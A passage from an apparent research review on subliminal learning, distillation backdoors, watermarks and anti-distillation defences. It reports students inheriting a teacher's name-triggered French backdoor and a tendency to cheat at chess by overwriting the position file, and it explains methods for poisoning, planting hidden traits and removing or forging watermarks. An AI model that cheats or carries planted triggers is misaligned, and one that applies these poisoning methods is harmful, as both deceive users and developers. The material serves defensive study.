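| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

For the first, the researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of rare words. The student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to everyday instructions, after the researchers removed anything about letters, counting or spelling. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same kind of instructions, scored 26.6%. The first student's improvement therefore came from the teacher's new skill, not from further training in general.

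The French answers are a backdoor triggered by a woman's name. The student was trained on about 90,000 number sequences that contained neither names nor French, yet it learned both to answer in French and when to do so. It never answered in French when the question contained a man's name or no name, but it did so 20.2% of the time for women's names that were not in the teacher's training data. Three repetitions gave 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%, so the average of 23.5% is rough.

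In the chess test, the model faces an opponent it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that records the position. The researchers used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. Each student played only 64 games, so its rate could easily be off by six points or more. But students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers never averaged more than 7.3%.

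Their most ambitious experiment tested a skill the student almost entirely lacked. They built a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, which contained no digits, and its predictions explained 38%. The best weighted sum of the inputs explains 27%, so the student had learned something about the network that a weighted sum can't capture.

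That was the best of three random networks. For the other two, the students explained 21% and 25%, slightly less than a weighted sum could. Even so, more than 99% of their replies were in the right format, four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of the original model's.

These results also bear on Blank and colleagues' explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector on the small network's inputs and outputs, and it did as well as the student on the usual inputs. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. For letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% accuracy but got no counts above ten right, while the student got 11.1% of them right. A single vector may therefore account for preferences but not for skills. However, Dubiński and colleagues added the vector at only one layer and one position, so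 a less restricted vector might do better.

All four results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the student. In most of the experiments, they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which a developer can't do with only the teacher's text. When a student was trained on text alone, its predictions about the small network were no better than always giving the average answer. The backdoor did pass through text alone, but that took 4.5 million sequences and a different way of giving the teacher the behaviour. Even then, the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

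Whether the backdoor passed also depended on where the adapters were placed. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and other layers that process each token separately. With rank-8 adapters only in the attention layers, the backdoor passed. With rank-8 adapters throughout the model, the student answered in French at most 1% of the time. The researchers had also kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which a developer not trying to transfer a backdoor would have no reason to do.

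### Whether these results answer Nief and colleagues

Every student in *Beyond Owls* was trained with LoRA, so the experiments can't show whether complicated traits transfer under full fine-tuning. If anything, Nief and colleagues would have predicted that the results would be sensitive to the adapter.

Feng and colleagues ran part of the missing test by repeating two of the experiments with a separate learning rate for each rank. Fully fine-tuned students still improved at counting letters, but only about half as much as students with adapters. The backdoor passed best at ranks 3 to 8 and did not pass under full fine-tuning, even though those students matched the teacher's number sequences equally well. That run used about 90,000 sequences and one random seed, and a larger dataset might change the result, as it did for cats.

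The chess result fits less well with the view that the effect depends on familiar prompts. The students had trained on short requests for numbers, but in the test they played long games with many steps of written reasoning, so at least one trait can survive a large change of context. But Dubiński and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of system prompts, so the effect in chess may still have depended on something common to both settings, such as the markers between turns.

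LoRA makes subliminal learning of simple preferences much easier but isn't necessary for it. Nief and colleagues' conclusion still holds for backdoors, because none of these studies transferred one without an adapter.

### Traits that pass by accident and traits that somebody plants

In the cat experiment, the researchers chose the teacher's trait, but nobody designed the number sequences to carry it. A developer could also pass on a trait unknowingly. Suppose training has made a company's model slightly prone to cheating on tests, and the company uses it to write harmless exercises for the next version. If the next version starts from the same base model, it may acquire some of that tendency, although no exercise mentions cheating.

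A backdoor such as the one with French answers normally begins when someone trains the teacher to respond to a trigger. That person may have intended it only for the teacher's own users. If a developer later trains a student on the teacher's outputs, the student could inherit the backdoor without either person intending it to spread.

An attacker can also transfer a trait by selecting from existing data, without writing anything new. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, in which the attacker takes a collection of paired good and bad answers and keeps the pairs where a prompt about loving owls most increases a model's preference for the good answer. A student trained on those pairs acquires a liking for owls.

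In phantom transfer, a teacher told to favour, say, Catholicism answers everyday questions in ordinary text, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the religion. The preference can pass even to students from other model families, which would help an attacker who doesn't know which base model the victim uses. However, Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the filtered answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they made new data with a stricter filter, students with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often, so some of the transfer probably came from hints that a very careful reader could have noticed.

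The evidence for hidden transfer, accidental or planted, comes from experiments like these, in which researchers knew what trait to look for. Dubiński and colleagues write that they have not established how much this transfer matters in production, where training data are larger and more varied. If a chatbot uses a rival's name, that is not evidence of subliminal learning, because its training text may contain the name.

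The need for a shared base also limits which models are at risk. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude were training their own models, which would probably acquire few of Claude's hidden traits. Dubiński and colleagues tested a student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron. It scored 9.8% on letter counting before training and 9.5% after, but it reached 80.9% when they trained it on the task directly.

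A company is much more exposed if it trains each version of its assistant from the same base, using the previous version's answers. So are the many developers who build on the same open models. If one firm fine-tunes a Qwen model and publishes a dataset of its answers, a second firm that trains its own copy of that Qwen model on the dataset meets the main condition for subliminal learning, even if the two firms have never been in contact.

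## Decoys aimed at those who copy models

Traits can pass from a teacher model to its student by accident, but a company can also plant them to catch or hinder anyone who trains on its model's outputs without permission. A decoy meant to catch copiers has different requirements from one meant to hinder them.

A decoy meant to prove copying has to leave a mark that a model would almost never have by chance, and the decoy's owner has to show that the mark existed before the student did. To deter copying, a company has to let copiers know that decoys exist and make them expect using one to harm them, but it doesn't have to say which items are decoys. A decoy meant to make the copy worse has to get past the copier's filters and do damage that later training doesn't repair, while leaving the output useful to paying customers.

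Kaspersky created fake detections in 2010 to prove that other vendors were copying its verdicts. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a close equivalent for language models in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. They wrote plausible passages about an entity that doesn't exist and added them to training text. A filter is less likely to remove these passages than to remove an odd string of characters, because they read like ordinary prose. The text's owner can check a suspect model by asking it about the entity. Models memorised the invented facts better when the passages were longer, more numerous and more varied. The method suits the owner of a text collection better than a chatbot company, which would have to show the false statements to its customers.

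### The fake tools in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. It gives Claude definitions of the tools it can use, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic published a version on March 30, 2026 that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's more than 512,000 lines of source code.

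Programmers who read the code found an anti-distillation setting. When it was on, the program sent Anthropic's servers a request to add fake tool definitions to the instructions Claude received. The program sent this request only if Anthropic had built the feature into that copy, the user was running the official command-line version with a direct connection to Anthropic, and a switch that Anthropic controlled remotely was on.

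The code shows that Anthropic's engineers had written a way to request fake tools, and the setting's name leaves little doubt that they meant it to counter distillation. The code doesn't show whether Anthropic ever turned the setting on, or for how many customers. It also doesn't include the fake tools, which apparently came from the servers.

Commentators inferred that the fake tools would pollute the data of anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a rival model. That is plausible, but the mechanism is less clear. If the servers added the fake tools' definitions after a request arrived, a recording made on the user's side would not contain them. The recording would include a fake tool only if Claude mentioned it or tried to use it, which could also disrupt an honest customer's work. Anthropic may instead have wanted proof of copying, since an invented tool name in a rival model's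 output would be hard to explain otherwise.

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a spokesperson acknowledged that a release had "included some internal source code" and blamed human error. The spokesperson also said the code contained dozens of features that appeared finished but had not shipped. Axios' examples do not include the fake tools, and neither article reports any comment from Anthropic about them.

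There appears to be no published evidence that the fake tools affected a competitor's model. An outsider could check whether rival models try to use the fake tools, but would first need to know the tools' names.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one widely studied scheme, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to pick a "green list", a pseudo-random share γ of the vocabulary. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more probable and repeats the process for the next token, with a new list. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the score is

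*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's pattern. The paper calls such text radioactive, a term earlier researchers had used for marked images. The student model learns only a slight preference for particular tokens after particular sequences, so a tester needs a lot of text to detect it.

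Suppose the green list covers 25% of the vocabulary and 26% of the student's tokens are green. Over 1,000 tokens, that excess gives a *z* of 0.73, which chance alone would reach nearly a quarter of the time. Over 100,000 tokens, it gives a *z* of 7.3, which chance alone would reach less than once in a trillion trials.

The researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, mixed them in various proportions with similar unwatermarked text, and trained an older Llama model on each mixture. The table gives the share of watermarked text at which they could detect the trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a model never trained on such text would produce an equally strong result less than once in 100,000 tests.

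| What the tester has | Watermarked share of training data |
|---|---|
| The student's weights and a record of the text it copied | 1% |
| Only the student's answers, and a record of the text it copied | 1% |
| The student's weights, but no record | 5% |
| Only the student's answers, and no record | About 10% |

A company that suspects a rival's chatbot is usually in the position described in the last row. Having the student's weights helps because the tester can feed the student watermarked text and see which token it gives the highest probability at each point.

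A careless test can lead to a false accusation against a developer. The prompts in these tests contain watermarked text, and a model may repeat parts of it in its answers. At first the researchers counted those repetitions, and models that had never trained on watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the test that used only their answers, even though the researchers counted each sequence of tokens only once. Leaving out sequences that had already appeared in the prompt fixed the problem. Anyone who publishes an accusation based on a watermark should also publish the test.

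Raising the probability of green tokens slightly distorts what the model writes. A newer watermark from Meta, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TextSeal*, avoids this. For each candidate token *v*, the program computes a pseudo-random number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. It then chooses the token with the largest value of

*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

where *p*ᵥ is the token's probability under the model. A token with a probability of 0.5 and a number of 0.8 scores 0.8², or 0.64. One with a probability of 0.1 scores only 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, even with a number of 0.9. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark.

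The drawback is that with a single key, the same question always gets the same answer. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. It slows generation by at most 0.3%, and people who compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages noticed no difference in quality. Customers who ask for several answers and keep the best one may still have less variety to choose from.

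Meta's researchers also trained a small student model on a larger model's watermarked solutions to maths problems, and detected the watermark's trace in the student with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermark did not hurt the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on solutions without a watermark. But the conditions for detection were ideal, since the testers had the student's weights and its exact training text, and all of that text was watermarked.

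With less access, the trace can be impossible to find. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for two other watermarks using only their student models' output. They found no trace of either in a million tokens when the watermark depended on the three preceding tokens, as TextSeal's did in Meta's test. A watermark that depends on fewer tokens is easier for a student model to learn.

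Pan and colleagues also removed inherited watermarks almost completely while leaving the student about as capable as before. Some of the team worked at Zhipu, one of the laboratories that Anthropic later accused of distillation. Even ordinary further training weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues trained a watermarked student again on human text in 2024, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence of the watermark.

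Someone can also forge a company's watermark in other text by starting with a student model that has inherited it, as *DITTO* (2025) describes. A developer who trained on the forged text could then appear to have copied a model they had never used. Watermarks are therefore most useful for catching copiers who take no precautions, and even then the company needs other evidence, such as account records.

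### Text that trains a worse student

A provider can also choose its model's words so that a student model trained on them learns badly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before an answer. The provider doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

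Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its error on some test, such as a set of maths problems. One training step on a token *x* moves the weights by η∇log *p*(*x*; θ), where *p*(*x*; θ) is the probability the proxy gives that token and η is the size of the step. If the step is small, the proxy's error changes by about

η∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log *p*(*x*; θ)

A positive value means that training on the token makes the proxy worse at maths. Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, but the same product also measures how quickly log *p*(*x*; θ) changes when the weights move in the direction ∇ℓ(θ), which increases the error. The provider can therefore make a second copy of the proxy, shifted slightly in that direction, and compare the two:

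Δ(*x*) = [log *p*(*x*; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log *p*(*x*; θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number. Tokens that are more probable in the worsened copy are the ones that would make a student worse. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*ₜ(*x*)/τ + λΔ(*x*))

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's own probability, τ controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

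Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, with τ equal to 1. If λΔ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the other two, the probabilities become about 36%, 64% and 0.2%. The defence has reversed the order of the two plausible tokens, but the implausible one is still rare. Raising λ makes the text worse for training students, but also makes implausible tokens more common.

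In the researchers' main test, a teacher model that still answered 70% of maths problems correctly produced reasoning that left the student model worse than it was before training. Simply making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

But 70% is a poor result for that teacher. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) measured its unaltered accuracy on GSM8K at 88.9%. If the tests are comparable, customers would lose about one correct answer in five. The reasoning also gets worse. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples at about 70% accuracy, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", says it isn't designed to help with sales calculations, and then solves the sales problem correctly. This would bother customers who want to check the working, though perhaps not those who read only the answer.

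The defence also slows the teacher model down. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that a batch of answers took 89.2 seconds with the defence and 25.8 seconds without it, and that the defence needed about twice the memory. Their alternative, CALA, took 31.5 seconds per batch because it trains a small adapter in advance to make similar changes, so the provider doesn't have to run the proxy for every answer. CALA's text was more fluent, but when the researchers audited 50 reasoning traces from each method, they judged only 36 of CALA's and 31 of antidistillation sampling's fully valid.

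They also tested a copier who discards the 20% of traces that look least like normal text. The table gives the student's accuracy on GSM8K before and after this filtering, at four strengths of defence.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student, antidistillation sampling | After filtering | Student, CALA | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| About 84% | 55.7% | 56.7% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
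| About 79% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| About 65% | 38.6% | 41.3% | 34.2% | 44.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Still, filtering clearly helped the student more against CALA, and at the two strongest settings it eliminated CALA's advantage.

Hartman and colleagues found antidistillation sampling easier to defeat. They classified about 59% of the text in its reasoning traces as meaningless, and a copier who asked each question several times and removed repetitive answers trained a clearly better student. But even the weakest setting they tested cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.6%, so the 59% figure may come from a harsher defence than any provider would use.

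Their own method, TARS, deletes sentences of planning, doubt or self-checking from the teacher's finished reasoning traces. The answers stay the same, but the reasoning becomes harder to follow as more sentences are deleted. On GSM8K, a language model rated the original traces 4.89 on a five-point scale for coherence and fluency. Deleting up to five sentences lowered the score to 4.68, and deleting up to ten lowered it to 3.12. The gaps also make the text harder for a language model to predict, so a filter like the one in Dao and colleagues' test might catch it.

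All these studies measured the student straight after distillation, although a serious competitor would probably keep training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the altered text initially made the students worse, but after reinforcement learning they did almost as well as a student trained on normal text. They also did better than a model given reinforcement learning without distillation, so the copier still gained from the altered text.

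The damage lasted only at the highest strength, when the teacher itself had become useless. Javaheri and colleagues think customers would not accept even a 10% loss. They tested only small students, and only on mathematics, so a larger model might recover better or worse. But their result is strong evidence against judging these defences by the student's first score.

The same mathematics may be more useful for proving copying. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a proxy to find the tokens that would best teach a student the green-list pattern. They adjust each token's score in proportion to

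Δ(*x*) = *q*(*x*)(1 − *L*) if *x* is green, and −*q*(*x*)*L* if it is not

where *q*(*x*) is the token's probability under the proxy and *L* is the total probability of all green tokens. If *L* is 0.4, a green token with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.18, but one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.006. An ordinary watermark would raise both equally, although the second would rarely be a sensible choice.

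At the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, this method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green-list watermark. Even a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for a public accusation, but testing more text would strengthen it. Under the formula Xu and colleagues use, doubling the number of tokens tested squares the p-value if the student's preference for green tokens stays the same.

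### The argument over legitimacy

The case for decoys is partly economic. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method in general, but objects that competitors who use it covertly can acquire another laboratory's work for a fraction of the time and money. It also argues that copying is a safety risk, because a copy may have dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

Blocking copiers is difficult because their requests look like everyone else's. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. A student and a copier may both ask for a detailed proof, and a provider that refuses or shortens it to stop the copier also fails the student. In principle, a decoy avoids this problem because everyone gets an answer and only those who train on it are affected. Savani and colleagues point out that fear of distillation already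 gives companies a reason to hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so a good decoy could let customers see more of it.

Because ℓ in antidistillation sampling can measure almost anything, a provider could also try to make copies worse at one particular skill, such as hacking, without harming their other abilities. That would be easier to justify than making them worse at school mathematics, but nobody in these studies tested it.

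The first objection to antidistillation sampling concerns customers, who pay for the best answer the model can give but get one that the provider has altered for reasons unrelated to their question. Dao and colleagues, who are developing such a defence, warn that it could reduce readability and trust. If the provider keeps the defence secret, a customer who finds nonsense in the reasoning can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the provider put it there.

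Other people may train on the same text innocently. Customers post a model's answers online, where developers who never agreed to the provider's terms collect them. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that some people paid to write training examples had used ChatGPT to do it, so a developer who paid for human work could have received a model's output instead. Hartman and colleagues treat antidistillation as a form of data poisoning, and a developer who collected the text in good faith would see little difference between the two. The people who use that developer's model would also be worse off, much as Jiangmin's customers would have been if Kaspersky really faked detections for Jiangmin to copy.

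Defenders could reasonably guess that this harm would be small for a developer who collects web pages, since only a little of the text would be altered. These studies didn't measure that, because their students trained on altered text alone.

Javaheri and colleagues' result is a more serious problem for the defenders. Reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage, but it is expensive. A large laboratory that copies on purpose can afford it. The defence could therefore do the most lasting harm to people it wasn't aimed at, such as students and small companies that fine-tune a model on a public dataset and often can't afford the repair.

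Providers may also have less need to make copies worse if they can stop copiers from collecting their models' outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This is the company's own estimate, and it measures how much text copiers obtain, not how good their models become. If it holds up, it weakens the argument for giving every customer altered text.

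Watermarks are much easier to defend. A good one has little effect on customers and does no measurable harm to a student model, so the main risk is a false accusation, which a published test and supporting evidence can make less likely. A company can also tell its customers about a watermark without losing much, which may deter some copiers. Telling them that its model's reasoning contains deliberate flaws would be much harder.

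## What stops the spread

Defences can act before a false label enters a shared pool, when a vendor or developer adopts it, when somebody counts the votes, or after it has done harm. Antivirus companies have used most of their defences for years. The evidence on defences for language models comes mainly from small experiments.

### VirusTotal's rules of May 2016

In early 2016, the older antivirus companies were growing frustrated with newer ones that took VirusTotal's data and contributed nothing. Trend Micro's Raimund Genes claimed that some small firms used the data instead of their own signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*. VirusTotal had no service without the older companies' engines, and it feared that the companies would withdraw them, according to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*.

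VirusTotal's new rules required vendors to show their own engine publicly. New engines also needed a certification or an independent review from testers who followed AMTSO's practices. VirusTotal set up an address for reporting abuse and said it would cut off users who didn't comply.

The testing rule surprised AMTSO, according to its general manager, Dennis Batchelder, who had earlier investigated the printer false alarms at Microsoft. AMTSO's *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* then proposed that vendors who wanted the feeds should share samples in both directions and enter public tests. But the rule is better at keeping out bad engines than at keeping out copiers, because a test measures how often an engine is right, and a vendor that copies good engines will often be right.

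The rules changed behaviour quickly. Within days, Palo Alto Networks (2016) wrote that VirusTotal had cut off unlimited access to ratings for companies that didn't share their own. In just over three months, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Invincea and Carbon Black had joined AMTSO and taken steps to comply. Invincea's chief executive agreed that some newer companies had been "leeching". The testing rule was still in force in November 2017, when VirusTotal (2017) announced that AV-Test was reviewing Avast's technology.

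This evidence shows that more vendors contributed, but it doesn't show that fewer copied. Nobody appears to have measured copying before and after the change. More than two years after it, Zhu and colleagues found engines following one another, and in 2025 AV-Comparatives thought copying was increasing.

The rules also leave gaps. Eugene Kaspersky warned that copiers could still query the free website automatically while hiding who they were, and pointed out that VirusTotal isn't the only multi-scanner. Vendors that contribute an engine keep their access, and since 2025 VirusTotal has offered them a free "feed of blindspots". If the feed consists of files that other engines flag and the contributor's own engine doesn't, vendors still receive the files whose verdicts they would be most tempted to copy, as they did in 2008.

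Researchers could measure influence only because public engines let outsiders see when a vendor changes its verdict. But VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) barred users from using the service to "bait any actor in the anti-malware space". That ruled out the most informative test, a repeat of Kaspersky's experiment with harmless files.

VirusTotal's paid services now appear to come under Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*. These terms bar customers from using the output of Google's generative AI features to create or improve similar models. Such a rule stops customers who intend to keep their agreements. Anthropic says the laboratories it accused used thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a contract alone would not have stopped them.

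### Checking the file, then the rule

A vendor can protect itself from copied verdicts by examining every file. To protect itself from altered copies of real programs, it also has to test each new detection rule on clean files. Suppose a bad rule matches one harmless program in 100,000. If the vendor tests the rule on a million harmless programs chosen at random, it should find about ten matches, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. But if every matching program comes from one small publisher whose programs the vendor hasn't collected, it will find none, however many other programs it tests.

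VirusTotal Monitor, a service for software developers, gives antivirus vendors evidence of their own false detections, which the ordinary feed of rivals' verdicts does not provide. Developers upload their programs to private storage, and VirusTotal scans them every day. According to VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners*, its staff first verify who the developer is, and a vendor receives a file only when its engine flags it.

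Developers can also use Monitor before a release. A service like this could have warned Kaspersky in 2012 that its engine would flag the Steam update. The service protects only developers who sign up, and each antivirus company still has to correct its own engine. A verified developer can unknowingly upload an infected program, so a vendor shouldn't automatically clear a file because of its source.

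AVG and Kaspersky both changed their systems after receiving altered files, but published few details. The files then stopped reaching AVG but kept arriving at Kaspersky. A good filter makes such files harmless, but whoever sends them may keep sending them.

### Counting related engines once

Researchers who label files by counting detections can reduce the effect of copying after it has happened by giving less weight to engines that share verdicts. In the earlier example of 15 groups of four identical engines, about 14% of harmless files reached a threshold of four detections. If each engine gets a quarter of a vote, a file needs detections from four separate groups to reach the threshold, and only about one in 80,000 harmless files does.

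However, some real malware no longer reaches the threshold, because only one or two groups detect it. With a threshold of two groups, about 1% of harmless files would count as malware. The better threshold depends on whether the researcher minds missed malware more than false labels.

Weighting the engines also requires knowing which ones are related. Those relationships change with licences and ownership, and the engines that seemed to follow others on Windows files led them on Android apps. A researcher therefore needs recent weights for the kind of file under study.

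Some researchers have instead relied on engines with good reputations. Zhu and colleagues found ten papers that used a hand-picked set of trusted engines, with no clear criterion for choosing them. One paper trusted five engines, only two of which were on another paper's list. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the trusted engines weren't always more accurate than other engines, and some produced many false positives on disguised programs.

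No weighting scheme can correct a mistake that most of the engines make independently. A researcher would need ground truth to discover the mistake.

### Provenance, human text and checked answers

Knowing where each piece of training data came from helps model developers in the same way that knowing which engines are related helps people who use antivirus verdicts. A useful record would name the model that wrote a text, its version, its base model and its instructions. If 50 pages written by one teacher model gave the same year for a treaty, a developer could then count them as one source, and find them all if the teacher turned out to be wrong. Web pages rarely come with such a record, and a supplier of training data may not know, or may not disclose, that its teacher model had extra training.

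Collections of human-written text with known dates are valuable because keeping the original data limits model collapse, and text from before chatbots were common is very unlikely to contain chatbot mistakes. Such text still contains plenty of human mistakes, and it can't cover later events.

Developers can check some answers directly, by running a program against tests or putting a formal proof through a proof checker, and discard whatever fails. This removes an error no matter how many models repeat it, but it works only as well as the tests. Most history, medical advice and political judgement have no comparable test.

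A correct answer can also carry a hidden trait, because there are many correct ways to write it. A test can reject wrong solutions to a maths problem, but it does not distinguish between right ones.

Choosing a teacher with a different base model reduces this risk considerably, as the experiments with cat preferences showed, but any student can still learn visible errors from its teacher. A developer who buys data also may not know the teacher's base model, and the best available teacher may be an earlier version of the developer's own model.

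### Why filters miss hidden traits

A content filter checks one training example at a time, so it can miss a hidden trait that consists of slight preferences across thousands of them. In the earlier case, the owl-loving teacher gives a certain ordinary reply 6% of the time and the neutral teacher gives it 5% of the time, so nothing in the reply itself would justify filtering it out.

Across 10,000 prompts with a reply like that, the total count would typically favour the owl-loving teacher by about 20,000 to one. The data therefore contains the evidence, but finding it this way requires knowing which preference to look for.

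The 2026 research on phantom transfer found the same weakness in ordinary prose. A stricter filter weakened the effect, so removing hints that a careful reader could notice is worthwhile, but such a filter doesn't help when the only signal is a choice between equally innocent answers. Rewriting the text may not help either. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a trait survived rewriting when the teacher and student shared a base model.

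Liu and colleagues instead measure, during training, how far the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers have moved towards the trait, and add a penalty when the movement goes outside a narrow range. This cut the share of harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But they had to know the trait to build the measurement, and a developer who already knows the trait can simply test for it.

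### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method that removes that requirement. STIFLE assumes that a teacher model's trait affects all its outputs in much the same way, while the skills it teaches vary from task to task.

The teacher writes several datasets on unrelated tasks. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each, then subtract the original weights to get the weight change Δⱼ from dataset *j*. They average these changes to get Δ̄, and calculate a matrix *S* that records how much the changes vary in each direction. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

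*û* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖*S*⁻¹Δ̄‖

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose four datasets move a model along the trait's direction by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and along the direction of some skill by 2, 2, 6 and 6. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4, so dividing gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, and the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

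Egan and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error. They define a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its average. In this example, the inconsistency is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill. The part of the estimate that points away from the trait makes up at most (0.01/0.25)², or 0.16%, of the estimate's squared length, plus a small term for assumptions that don't hold exactly. One assumption is that the trait doesn't grow stronger when a dataset uses more of a skill.

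They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with teacher models told to love particular animals. The ten tasks, each with 10,000 filtered examples, included lists of numbers, lists of minerals, computer code, maths reasoning and news summaries. Transfer was uneven. A preference for whales passed almost completely through the news summaries, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

For each test, they estimated the direction *û* from nine students and corrected the tenth by subtracting α times the part of its weight change that lay along *û*. For owls and butterflies on the five tasks they plotted, some α between 0 and 1 returned the preference to its original level without harming task performance.

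Larger values of α revealed what the trait was. At α = 1 the subtraction removes the whole component, and at α = 6 it leaves five times as much pointing the other way. Between about 5 and 8, the model brought up the animal even when asked about other subjects, such as the capital of France. The direction may encode the topic more than the attitude, since reversing it did not make the model avoid the animal, and students of cat-hating teachers had also named the cat more often.

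A developer could therefore push a model along the direction, read its answers and find a trait that nobody had thought to test for. But the method returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, because nine weight changes in a space with millions of dimensions will almost always match exactly along some direction. The match isn't evidence of a trait until somebody sees the model's behaviour change, and the change might be harmless, such as a habit of answering briefly.

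The experiments used one model, small adapters and animal preferences, and the same system prompt produced the trait in every task. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes unevenly to the student is largely benign, because the student won't show it reliably. That is too optimistic for backdoors, which can do their damage in one narrow setting and which the paper names as a subject for future work.

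### When clean data strengthens the poison

Diluting suspect data with clean data can limit the spread. In earlier research on subliminal learning, transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But dilution can have the opposite effect if the suspect examples share a feature that the clean ones lack.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect.

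They found the same pattern in three settings without subliminal learning.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

For the 19th-century style, the poisoned examples gave Michael obsolete bird names, and the clean ones gave other people current names. The harmful answers came from a model trained on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction that asked for cheating. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is supposed to keep the model from behaving badly without that instruction. The last row covers a small image network and digits with a white patch in the corner.

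Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the request for numbers always occur together, so the student can associate German with either. It tends to choose the request, which is the larger feature, and the trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that requests for numbers don't go with German, which leaves the name. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversations mentioning Michael is

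*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

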